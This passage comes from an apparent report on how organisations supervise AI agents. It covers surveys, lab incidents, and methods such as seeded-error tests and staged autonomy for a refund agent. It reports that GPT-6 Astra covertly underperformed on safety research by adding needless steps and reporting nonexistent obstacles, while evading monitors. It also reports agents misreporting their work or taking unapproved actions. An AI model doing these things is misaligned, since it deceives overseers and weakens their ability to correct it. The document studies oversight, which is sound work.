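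Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, but the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents happened during training and testing. A company needs another check before it gives an unreleased agent access to tools, because the agent may do damage before the company considers releasing it.

It is also hard to tell from outside how well a model must do to be released. By November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have considered this fault minor. Outsiders could better judge the decision to release the model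 if companies published the results they require before release.

### Did the laboratories become better supervisors?

There is some evidence that OpenAI learned from earlier incidents. It took about eight weeks to shut down the test after first seeing the message board, but less than three hours to stop the training run in September. It took weeks to tell the Australian government about one breach and two days to report another. On 16 September it published a framework for tracking and disclosing such behaviour, with six reports on earlier cases. In November it gave four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

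But these comparisons involve only a few incidents, all of which someone eventually noticed. A company can get faster at responding to alerts and still miss behaviour that doesn't trigger one.

OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-6 Astra added unnecessary steps to safety research tasks, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. Monitors did not flag a problem in most of these sessions. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as capabilities work. thezvi reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that the model met about 10% of the hidden requirements when the tasks were described as safety research and 16% when they were described as capabilities work. One researcher said there was no evidence that the model was underperforming strategically.

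The case gives some reason for hope, because people who knew the work noticed something that automated monitoring had missed. That is a good reason to keep experienced staff close to an agent. But the case also gives reason for worry, since the behaviour had not appeared in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and experience with that model would not have led them to expect it.

Other evidence suggests that experience has not kept pace with new models. Anthropic says its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in its July incidents, and that the most worrying behaviour remains difficult to find in advance. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), OpenAI was still warning in December that good results on fixed tests do not guarantee good behaviour in use. The company recommends combining such tests with monitoring of real use and deliberate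 attempts to provoke failures. This advice is sensible, but it also means that OpenAI does not expect to predict every failure.

In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in November, California alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, and that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the culture is as alleged, more experience would help only if managers were also willing to slow down. Pressure to keep to a launch schedule similarly made it harder for NASA to act on what its engineers knew.

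There is better evidence that the laboratories have learned to respond to incidents than to predict them. Good response procedures also remain useful when the model changes. But inexperience alone does not explain the Hugging Face breach, since staff had seen the message board and the leaders who handled the July response did not know about it.

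## Surveys: what managers say about their own oversight

The companies' case reports and the laboratories' accounts don't show how common good supervision is. Researchers can survey thousands of managers about it, but the answers record what managers believe about their own companies. A manager who has never noticed an agent's error may believe it makes none.

### How much authority agents already have

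The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026. It defined agents as AI systems built on foundation models that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps by themselves, and asked "to what extent" each business function used them. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Even in the leading functions, such as IT, only about one respondent in ten reported scaling agents, so many of the larger companies scaling them may use them widely in one department and hardly at all elsewhere.

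Many companies already divide the work by risk. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 53% of respondents let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review higher-risk actions. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% reported fully autonomous agents. Token Security, a security company, sponsored the survey of 418 IT and security professionals (IT Brief UK, *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds*, 2026).

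The 53% have adopted the arrangement that advocates of starting small recommend, but the figure doesn't show whether their staff learned anything from the low-risk work. The limits may also be weak. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of respondents require human approval, 24% require a log entry, and only 11% block the action automatically. If the retailer only logged breaches, an agent with a $50 refund limit could still issue a $60 refund.

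Other companies seem to have widened agents' authority before they were ready, rather than starting small. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. It found that 70% let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. The article names no sponsor but quotes Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells security software. He says organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

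### Broad confidence and narrower questions

Three surveys let us compare managers' general confidence with their answers to a more specific question. They are the survey of 1,100 decision-makers, the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, and one by OneTrust, which sells governance software. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* reports the OneTrust survey but does not give its sample size.

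| Respondents | Broad claim | Narrower answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | 84% have visibility into how AI systems access data and other systems | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes |
| 418 IT and security professionals | 68% are highly confident in their visibility into agents | 82% discovered agents they had not known about in the past year |
| OneTrust's respondents | About three-quarters are confident in their ability to carry out governance activities | 5% say their organisation has defined coordination and accountability across the AI lifecycle |

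A manager can truthfully give both answers in the top row. The retailer's head of IT may know that the refund agent can reach the order and payment systems, yet be unable to find out which version of the returns policy it used when it paid a particular customer in March. If so, she could not investigate a disputed refund. Assuming the same people answered both questions, at least 35% of the 1,100 respondents were in roughly her position.

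By the same arithmetic, at least half of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents were both highly confident and had recently found an agent they didn't know about. Some may have become confident because they searched for forgotten agents and registered them. The 18% who found none are not necessarily the safest, since a company that never searches will not find any.

Managers' general confidence is therefore weak evidence that their company could reconstruct a particular failure. Participants' confidence in the coding experiment was a similarly poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. An owner would learn more by asking her staff to explain a particular refund from last month than by asking whether they have good visibility.

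Managers are also less confident about the future. *The State of the Agent*, a report by the data-security company Rubrik's Zero Labs unit, finds that 86% of IT and security leaders expect agents to outpace their company's safeguards within a year. Rubrik Zero Labs infers that most of them will soon lose the chance to define what agents may do. That goes too far, because the respondents were predicting a problem they could still act to prevent.

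Vanson Bourne, a research firm, surveyed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* reports that 87% said their organisation needs a better way to approve, monitor and control the use of AI. That question is so broad that few managers would disagree. The difference between companies is more informative, because they all answered the same question. Among companies with revenue up to $5 billion, 90% wanted improvement, compared with 70% of larger ones.

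The same survey found that 87% wanted faster authorisation for AI projects, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective controls. These two goals are compatible if many approvals are unnecessary. For example, a retailer could stop reviewing each $10 refund and spend the time on $400 refunds. Vanson Bourne's questions covered five kinds of AI, including predictive analytics and older forms of process automation, so the answers aren't specifically about agents.

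### Who owns a decision

In the Vanson Bourne survey, 37% said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision. IBM, which sells AI technology and consulting, commissioned Censuswide to survey 3,221 executives about responsibility in September 2026. They worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Of these executives, 98% said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when they named the role responsible for harm caused by agents, only 17% chose the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer.

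The other 83% may still have had someone in charge, since one company might reasonably choose its head of customer service and another its finance director. The 17% figure shows that companies have no standard choice of who is in charge, but the 37% figure is better evidence of confusion within them.

Nandakumara would make the business leader who approved the agent's use responsible for the outcome, and the head of security responsible for access limits and shutdown. He warns that security staff otherwise end up responsible for business decisions because nobody else has been named.

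Organisations can also have rules about decisions that not everyone follows. In November, IBM (2026) published a survey of more than 1,600 chief AI officers and people in equivalent jobs. While 73% had defined where human oversight is non-negotiable, 61% said their organisation had clear rules about who can make AI decisions and applied them consistently. Many of these officers probably helped to write the rules, so their employees might give a lower figure.

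### Whether agents need new management methods

In 2025, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of academics and practitioners whether they agreed that "holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions requires new management approaches." The *Review*'s *Agentic AI at Scale* reports that 69% agreed and 25% disagreed. The panellists were invited experts, not a sample of managers, so their reasons matter more than the percentages.

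Those who agreed said that agents work quickly and need explicit limits. Jai Ganesh of Harman International wants companies to define which decisions an agent may make and how confident it must be to proceed without asking. Managers often leave such limits unstated with human workers. The retailer can tell a new employee to be generous to loyal customers and expect her to realise that this doesn't cover a $900 sofa, but it may have to give an agent an exact dollar limit. Shelley McKinley of GitHub argued that companies designed their current workflows for a slower pace and need new ones that let people trace AI decisions and intervene.

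Ben Dias of IAG replied that managers already delegate to people whose decisions they can't fully predict, and stay accountable by setting boundaries and monitoring results. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai pointed out that society already governs fast, complex systems such as aviation and nuclear power. He suspects that calls for new methods often help companies avoid naming one accountable person. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF objected that software cannot be accountable. Some of the 25% may therefore have rejected the wording of the statement rather than the need for new methods.

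The sceptics are more convincing about ownership, since a company needs no new theory to hold its head of customer service responsible for refunds. The majority is more convincing about daily supervision. An employee who misreads the returns policy affects only the customers she serves, and a colleague may overhear and correct her, whereas an agent can repeat the mistake across every request it receives. Shah's aviation example also partly supports the majority, because airlines rely on specialised training and accident investigation that an ordinary manager has never had to use.

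### What happens after an incident

Estimates of how many organisations have had an incident vary with what the researchers counted. In OneTrust's survey, nearly half the respondents said AI systems or agents had taken unapproved actions in the past year. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 65% had experienced an agent-related incident. Three in four of the 1,100 decision-makers reported an AI-related security issue or a warning sign of one. In IBM's September survey, 80% said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior executives.

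IBM's figure is the highest even though it counts only incidents that reached the top of the organisation. One reason may be that IBM included data exposure and poor decisions by any kind of AI. Only 35% of its respondents ran agents in production, so at least 45% had an incident reach that level without any agents in production. Some of those incidents may have come from trials of agents, but many probably involved other AI.

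Of the organisations whose leaders dealt with an incident, 40% changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. Market Business News notes that the others may have changed their software or trained their staff instead. When the retailer's payment system began to hold refunds on two-parcel orders, the retailer fixed a fault without changing its AI policy. A company could also rewrite its policy and leave the fault in place. Judging whether an organisation learned would require knowing whether the same kind of error happened again.

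OneTrust asked organisations that had experienced incidents how they responded. The most common response was training and AI literacy, followed by formal reviews and approvals, and by more monitoring or other controls. Training is the easiest of these to announce, but it may change little unless it covers the error that people missed.

### A link between controls and fewer incidents

Most of the surveys report practices and incidents separately, and some of those that compare companies do so by profit. McKinsey's "high performers", which attribute at least 5% of their operating profit to AI, were more likely to have decided when a person must check a model's output. IBM's survey of chief AI officers found that those with the best business results were nearly four times as likely to say they could quickly pause or redirect AI systems. Neither result shows that these companies had fewer failures,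 and successful companies may have more money to spend on oversight.

IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026) does link controls to incidents. With Oxford Economics, it surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April. The researchers scored each organisation's governance of agents on seven features:

- ownership
- access controls
- activity monitoring
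- ways to override the agent
- risk assessment before deployment
- procedures for undoing its actions
- a formal governance framework

The researchers used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that treats several observed features as signs of one underlying quality. Organisations with weak governance had more incidents as they added agents, while the incident rate at those with strong governance stayed fairly flat. IBM (2026) says in its press release that organisations that built controls into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents than those that relied on manual governance.

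The result is plausible, but it doesn't show that any one practice works. The seven features form a single score, so readers can't tell whether having a named owner reduces incidents on its own. The comparison also favours automatic controls over human review. If the comparison is sound, it gives the retailer a reason to enforce its $50 limit in the payment system, but it provides little evidence about whether reviewers learn from reading drafts.

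IBM's definition of an incident may also make automatic controls look more effective than they are. IBM counts unintended or harmful events that required human correction, so if software reverses a wrong refund by itself, the event is not counted, even though the agent has made just as many mistakes.

Organisations also appear to record very few of their agents' errors. The average respondent reported 54 incidents in the past year. The report forecasts that the average number of agents will grow by 38% to 1,661 by 2027, which implies about 1,200 at the time of the survey, or one incident a year for every 22 agents. The retailer's refund agent alone, at one error per 100 requests, would make about 1,460 errors a year. Better monitoring could therefore raise the number of recorded incidents and hide some of the benefit of the other controls.

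Organisations with built-in controls also deployed 16 times as many agents as those relying on manual governance. IBM reports that they had 25% fewer incidents, but does not say whether this refers to the total or to the rate per agent. If it refers to the total, their rate per agent was about 95% lower. So large a gap suggests that the two groups used agents for different work, or counted agents or incidents differently.

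IBM also has a commercial interest in the results, as do the security and governance companies behind several of the other surveys. Their figures may be accurate, but a sponsor can choose which questions to ask and which results to publicise. Aalto University's *SWAI Seminar April 2026* (2026) rates academic research on AI at work as slower and narrower than industry reports, but more transparent and rigorous. An independent survey could repeat IBM's comparison using the same definitions of "agent" and "incident" throughout, but it would still depend on companies knowing how many errors their reviewers had missed.

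## Measuring readiness before widening an agent's authority

A company can test its reviewers to find out how many errors they miss, which surveys can't establish. It needs this result before it widens an agent's authority, and should record it separately from the agent's performance. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, makes a similar separation in a framework for agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, a company first rates how it has deployed an agent, then checks whether its governance is mature enough for that deployment. If it isn't, the company can add controls or cut the agent's permissions until the existing controls suffice. But a company can have every listed control and still miss most of its agent's errors, so it also has to measure how well the controls work.

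### Two scorecards

The retailer could keep these records for its refund agent:

| Scorecard | Measure | What the retailer records |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Correction rate | Share of reviewed refunds that a person had to correct |
| Agent | Serious-error rate | Share of refunds paid to someone with no valid claim |
| Agent | Missed escalations | Cases the agent settled but should have passed to a person |
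| Agent | Needless escalations | Cases the agent passed on but could have settled |
| Organisation | Detection rate | Share of seeded errors (known errors planted as a test) that reviewers catch |
| Organisation | Agreement | How often two reviewers, working separately, reject the same refunds |
| Organisation | Prediction accuracy | How well staff forecast which requests the agent will get wrong |
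| Organisation | Time to notice | Time from an error until a person recognises it |
| Organisation | Time to stop | Time from then until the agent can no longer repeat it |

Organisations need to count missed and needless escalations separately, because the total number of escalations shows neither. Suppose 20 of the day's 400 requests need a person. The agent passes on 25, but only 15 of those needed a person. It has missed five cases and made ten needless escalations, which take an employee an hour at six minutes each. A manager who saw only the total would think the agent slightly too cautious. To find missed cases, someone has to check a sample of the requests the agent settled by itself.

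*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies using AI to do AI research record how severe each defect was, what kind of review the work had received and how long the defect went unnoticed. The retailer could add these details to its review log. If a customer reports a wrong refund two months after a reviewer approved it, the error should go on both the agent's and the reviewer's scorecards.

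Agents with similar accuracy may also need different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites research on two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Presumably it was easier to pick out the second system's doubtful cases. Over 10,000 refunds, at a minute per review, the first system would need 16 more hours of staff time.

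### Planting errors for reviewers to find

The retailer can't calculate a detection rate from ordinary work, because it doesn't know about the errors that everyone missed. It can instead plant errors and count how many are caught. The Transportation Security Administration tests American airport screeners this way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray feeds. Clinical laboratories also have to process samples whose correct results are known only to the people testing the laboratory.

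Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, give both examples and want AI companies to measure how many planted flaws get past their automated monitors and their human reviewers. They work at Apollo Research, which has run such tests on monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. They found no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate its human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

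At the retailer, someone outside the review team could take 20 old requests, change the names and dates, and attach a wrong decision to each. She could copy some errors from the review log and invent new ones. After making sure the payment system will block the 20 cases and no customer will receive a reply, she would mix them into the reviewers' ordinary work. She would then show the reviewers what they missed, giving them the prompt feedback that ordinary refunds rarely provide.

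Mitchell and colleagues point out that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so the tester should plant some errors in the agent's steps rather than its answer. For example, the agent might look up the wrong customer's order and refund the right amount only because both orders cost $34. The tester should also count how many correct refunds each reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 20 errors.

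The test will probably overstate how well people catch errors. Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test. Planting 20 errors among 300 real refunds also makes one case in 16 a planted error, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The retailer could make the test more realistic by spreading the 20 errors over several months, but it would have to wait that long for the result.

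Automatic checks need to be tested in the same way. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator who recreated specific failures to confirm that the tests detected them. The project had several backup monitors that checked whether steps in the backup process had happened, but not whether a usable backup existed. The retailer would make the same mistake if its alert checked that the agent had opened the courier's record but not that the record supported the refund.

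A cheaper method is to have two people review the same refunds separately, then compare the errors they find. Suppose one reviewer finds eight real errors and the other finds six, and four errors are on both lists. The second reviewer caught half of the first reviewer's eight, so if she catches half of all errors, her six imply a total of about 12. Together they found ten, which leaves about two that both missed. Their overall rate of agreement is almost useless, because most refunds are obviously correct. If each reviewer rejects two refunds in 100 but never the same ones, they agree on 96 of the 100 even though they agree on none of the errors.

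This estimate uses real errors and requires only a second reviewer's time. But it assumes the reviewers miss errors independently. If some errors are hard for everyone to spot, like the timetable defect that one participant in 12 caught, the estimate will be too low.

### Predicting what the agent will do

Reviewers may catch errors when they see them without understanding when to expect them. To test this, the retailer can choose some requests, ask staff for the probability that the agent will get each one wrong, and then run the agent on them without making any payments. The predictions can be summarised with a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the agent was wrong, 0 if it was right). A perfect score is 0.

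| Request | Hughes's prediction | Colleague's prediction | The agent was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged shirt | 10% | 10% | Right |
| One of two parcels missing | 80% | 10% | Wrong |
| Parcel eight days late | 10% | 10% | Right |
| Gift returned without a receipt | 30% | 10% | Right |
| Same claim sent by email and chat | 60% | 10% | Wrong |
| **Brier score** | **0.062** | **0.33** | |

Hughes's squared differences are 0.01, 0.04, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.16, which average 0.062. Someone who knew only that two of the five would go wrong, and so predicted 40% every time, would score 0.24. Hughes did much better than that, and the colleague did worse. Five requests are too few to judge anyone, so a real test should have at least 50.

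The test should include many difficult requests. If the agent gets 1% of ordinary requests wrong, a person who always predicts a 1% chance of error will score about 0.01, which looks excellent but requires no knowledge of which requests the agent tends to get wrong. The retailer should therefore compare each person's score with the score from always predicting the average error rate.

Predictions are also one of the few ways to check whether lessons from small refunds carry over to large ones. Before raising the limit, the retailer could ask staff to predict the agent's decisions on 50 old requests for between $50 and $1,000. If their predictions are no better than guesses based on the agent's average approval rate, their understanding of how it handles small refunds does not extend to large ones.

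### Timing the response

Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay after an error into the time from the agent's action to the alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to the fix. This division helps explain why OpenAI took so long to stop its training run on 20 September. A person began reviewing the monitor's alert after only three minutes, so most of the delay came after that, and a faster monitor would have made little difference.

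The retailer can measure its own delays with a drill. On a Saturday, it could have a copy of the agent issue wrong refunds in a test account, then record when someone notices and when someone stops the agent. Both times should be measured from the first wrong refund, because a team can look faster than it is if timing starts at the alert.

A drill should also include a surge of cases. If a fault causes the payment system to hold 400 refunds at once and each takes six minutes to settle, one employee needs 40 hours to clear them. In a more extreme example from Pistillo and colleagues, an incident that produced 5,000 alerts would take almost two years to review at 50 a week, roughly the number of transcripts that people at Anthropic review by hand. A company would presumably work faster in an emergency, but it should find out beforehand how much faster.

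### The Digital Apprentice

Several proposals turn an agent's record into a rule for promotion. In June 2026, Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, set out one of the most explicit. The company gives the agent a separate level of authority for each skill, so the refund agent might pay for late parcels itself but only draft decisions about damaged goods. There are four tiers:

- **Observe only.** The agent watches people work and produces nothing.
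- **Sandbox.** It writes drafts that have no outside effect, and a person reviews all of them.
- **Draft.** It prepares real work, and a person approves each item before it takes effect.
- **Autonomous.** It acts alone under monitoring, and people step in only for exceptions.

To move from observing to the sandbox, the agent needs only a person's authorisation after a period of observation. Later promotions depend on the correction rate, which Weber and Taneja calculate over a fixed number of consecutive outputs called a window:

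correction rate = outputs that a person corrected ÷ all outputs in the window

To be promoted, the agent needs a correction rate that is lower than it was three windows earlier and no higher than a fixed maximum. The windows used for promotion do not overlap, so the same good results cannot count twice. With windows of 500, the retailer would compare refunds 1,501–2,000 with refunds 1–500. If the company has a reliable automatic quality score, enough of the outputs must pass that too. Even then, the agent is promoted only when a person records an authorisation.

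The system lowers the agent's tier automatically if its correction rate rises above a set level or it is given work too different from what it has handled before. To regain the tier, the agent has to meet every condition again and a person has to approve the promotion again. Making promotion harder than demotion makes sense for refunds, because a mistaken promotion could cost thousands of dollars, while a needless demotion adds only a few hours of manual work.

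The weakness is that reviewers produce the correction rate. Suppose the maximum is 3%:

| | First window | Fourth window: better agent | Fourth window: tired reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Real errors | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Errors that reviewers corrected | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Correction rate | 4% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% | 32% |

The agent qualifies for promotion in both versions of the fourth window, although in one of them it has not improved. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this danger and recommend monitoring reviewers and seeding errors from time to time, but their formula does not use the results. The retailer could account for them by dividing the correction rate by the detection rate. If reviewers correct only real errors, this gives an error rate of 2% for the improved agent and 5% for the unchanged one.

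The rule has two other flaws. A consistently faultless agent would never qualify, because it can't improve on zero corrections. And once people intervene only for exceptions, they will record few corrections, so the correction rate might never rise far enough to trigger a demotion unless the retailer keeps checking a random sample of the agent's work.

Nobody has shown that the rule promotes the right agents. Weber and Taneja, who work for Pheo, ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition. One AI model wrote answers and another scored them. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 when the system had structured material about an expert's methods. It fell to 0.930 on unfamiliar topics and recovered when the system switched techniques. The pilot included no promotions or demotions, and no humans rated the answers.

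Other proposals are no better tested. *Soei* (2026) proposes giving coding agents more autonomy one class of task at a time, and demoting them automatically if, for instance, a new model makes their results worse. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) applies staged autonomy to a customer-service email agent, but describes the example as an illustration, not an empirical evaluation.

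### Meeting a target without better supervision

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) requires an agent that recommends actions to spend at least four weeks at that level, with people accepting more than 95% of its recommendations, before it may act alone. The agent must also pass security checks, show business value, have a clean incident record and get sign-off from several people. The framework's examples of what it may then do include processing customer refunds automatically, within limits.

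A 95% acceptance rate is a poor measure of readiness because reviewers can reach it by approving everything. Claude Code users approved 97% of single actions, so people may exceed the target whether or not they are paying attention. The four-week minimum is also a poor measure of experience, because the refund agent handles 11,200 requests in that time and an agent that prepares purchase orders might handle 20. The framework's only case is an unnamed healthcare IT team that approved more than 95% of its agent's recommendations unchanged within the first month, with no figure for how many of those approvals were correct.

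People can distort most of the other measures too:

- An owner can improve the agent's error rate by sending difficult requests to employees. The number of needless escalations should reveal this.
- Reviewers can create the appearance of progress by correcting trivial wording at first and ignoring it later.
- A tester can raise the detection rate by planting obvious errors, and reviewers can raise it by warning each other about them.
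- A manager can keep a clean incident record by calling a serious error minor.

Whoever wants the agent's authority widened should therefore not choose the test cases, plant the errors or decide which errors count as serious. At the retailer, a payments engineer could plant the errors and the finance team could classify them, using definitions that everyone agreed on before the trial. The retailer should also avoid punishing individual reviewers for low detection rates, because punishment would give them a strong reason to share the answers.

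### A ceiling that good results cannot raise

How much authority an agent should have depends on the risk involved as well as the agent's record. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil rates an agent's capability and its permitted autonomy on separate five-level scales. Staff first assess what the agent can do, which sets the highest level of autonomy they may consider. They then assess the risk at that level and, if it is unacceptable, consider the next level down.

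ExxonMobil has given two working systems one level less authority than they could handle. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could plan and carry out repairs alone, but a person supervises it and approves consequential repairs, because a bad one can corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision but may only advise, because engineers can't undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is in the well. Zheng and colleagues say these deployments demonstrate that the framework is effective, but they give no data on errors or incidents and no comparison with other methods. The deployments do show that a company can use such a scheme in practice.

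The framework includes organisational readiness but no way to score it. The retailer could use its second scorecard for this. If nobody can stop the agent at weekends, the retailer has a reason to keep the lower refund limit even if the agent could handle $1,000 refunds.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) proposes limiting how much authority an agent can gain from evidence it produces itself. When a person authorises the agent, they set a ceiling on what it may do under that authorisation. Good results can increase the agent's authority up to that ceiling, but only a new human authorisation can raise the ceiling. The paper's reason is that the agent may be able to influence its test results and task history, because these often come from the same sessions in which it would gain authority.

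Suppose the owner starts the refund agent with a limit of $50 per refund and sets a ceiling of $100. If the agent reports that all its refunds followed the policy, the retailer could count that report as evidence for raising the limit to $75, but the owner would have to authorise any limit above $100. Even below the ceiling, courier records, bank records and the judgement of a reviewer who has not read the agent's explanation would be better evidence, because the agent can't write them.

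Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent's effects will stay within the ceiling if software outside the agent's control checks every action that matters, the agent can't alter that software, the software correctly identifies what each action could do, and no agent can pass on more authority than it has. The proof doesn't show that the ceiling is set at the right level. Zhang and Zhang have not tested the scheme, and say that someone still needs to measure how often it would stop useful work.

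Conditions can also change while the agent stays the same. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that still applies. The retailer's record of October refunds will still be accurate in December, but it may not apply to the Christmas rush, when more customers are returning gifts. Shajari proposes software that reduces an agent's authority when the evidence supporting it stops applying and restores it when new evidence arrives. The software would also recheck each action just before it takes effect. If the owner lowered the refund limit at 10:30, the payment system would reject a refund above the new limit that it had approved at 10:00 but not yet paid. Shajari tested this approach only in simulated trading scenarios.

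### What 300 clean refunds can prove

Suppose the retailer checks a random sample of 100 refunds a week for three weeks, all for $50 or less, and finds no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors may still be above zero. If the agent made a serious error in 1% of refunds, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be about 5%. At higher rates the chance would be even smaller, so 1% is called the 95% upper bound. A shortcut, the rule of three, gives the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of cases, here 3/300.

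Medical researchers use this rule when nobody in a trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them also to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for harm. The retailer's reviewers caught 12 of 20 seeded errors, or 60%, so the serious error rate they record is about 0.6 times the true rate. Checking 300 refunds at this detection rate provides as much evidence as checking 180 perfectly, so the upper bound on the true rate is 3 ÷ 180, or about 1.7%.

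Twenty seeded errors give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. The 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%, and if the true rate is 39%, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors rises to about 2.6%. Because the 2.6% combines two uncertain estimates, it is a cautious planning figure and not an exact 95% bound.

Over 10,000 refunds, or 25 days of work, the possible losses would be:

| If reviewers catch | Upper bound on serious errors | Errors in 10,000 refunds | Most they could cost at $50 each | Most they could cost at $1,000 each |
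|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100 | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| 60% | 1.7% | 167 | $8,350 | $167,000 |
| 39% | 2.6% | 256 | $12,800 | $256,000 |

These are upper limits, and the agent may make far fewer serious errors or none. They hold only if the refunds are similar and independent, the model stays the same, and reviewers are about as good at catching real serious errors as planted ones. Independence is the most doubtful assumption for fraud, since a person who finds a trick that works will use it again. Three weeks without detected fraud may only mean that nobody had found such a trick yet.

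An overall figure can also hide a weak spot. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug-safety staff can apply the rule of three to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. If only six of the 300 refunds were for orders sent abroad, the upper bound for such orders would be 39% even with perfect reviewers. (The shortcut is inaccurate for so few cases, so this figure comes from the exact calculation.)

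### Deciding on $50 and $1,000

The retailer can reasonably keep the $50 limit. In the worst row of the table, serious errors cost up to $12,800 over 25 days, or about $7,700 if the average refund is $30. Going back to having an employee approve every refund would cost about $4,200, at a minute each and $25 an hour. Reviewers who catch 39% of 256 errors would stop about 100 of them and save $3,000. With a higher detection rate they would still stop at most about 100, because a higher rate also implies fewer errors to find. Approving every refund would therefore probably cost more than it saved, although checking a weekly sample is still worthwhile.

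This argument works only because the retailer can tolerate the errors nobody catches. If reviewers have stopped paying attention, reviewing will always seem to save very little, however badly the agent behaves.

The retailer should not yet raise the limit to $1,000. The table's last column shows what the same error rates would cost, but the sample contains no refunds above $50, so it provides no bound on the error rate for larger ones. Fraudsters may also behave differently when more money is available.

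To get the missing evidence, the retailer can let employees keep settling larger requests while the agent records what it would have done. Suppose there are 20 such requests a day, averaging $300, and each takes an employee six minutes, or $2.50 of their time. Even if employees make no serious errors, the agent would save money as long as it made fewer than one serious error per 120 of these refunds.

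If seeded false claims show that staff catch 90% of serious errors, the retailer needs 400 larger requests in which staff find no serious error before the upper bound on the rate of such errors falls to one in 120. That takes 20 days. If staff catch only 60%, it needs 600 requests and 30 days, so better supervision would let the retailer decide ten days sooner. Finding one serious error would not have to end the trial, but it would raise the number of requests needed from 400 to about 630.

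If the trial goes well and the second scorecard is also good, the retailer could first raise the limit to $200, with a cap of $2,000 a day on total refunds above $50. The trial can't show how fraudsters will respond once the agent actually pays refunds. The cap would limit losses if they found a way to exploit the agent, or if any of the estimates were wrong.

### When the record stops counting

Zhang and Zhang list changes that can make an old authorisation out of date, including new models, tools, tasks and safeguards. They don't think every change requires a new authorisation, since some make no difference to what the agent might do. The retailer could decide in advance how each change affects its scorecards:

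| Change | Agent's scorecard | Organisation's scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Start again at a low limit | Repeat the prediction and seeded-error tests |
| New tool, such as one that issues store credit | Start again for requests that use the tool | Plant errors that involve the tool, and check that staff can switch it off |
| New user group, such as business customers | Collect a separate record for them | Plant errors based on their typical claims |
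| New task, such as arranging exchanges | Collect a separate record for the task | Repeat every test on the new task |
| Half the reviewers leave | Keep the old record | Repeat every test |
| New payment software | Keep the record, but check that the refund limit still works | Repeat the stopping drill |

If the retailer rents its agent, the supplier may change the model without warning. The retailer should ask for notice in its contract. It could also run the same 50 old requests through the agent every week, and investigate if the decisions suddenly change.

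### The cost of testing and of waiting

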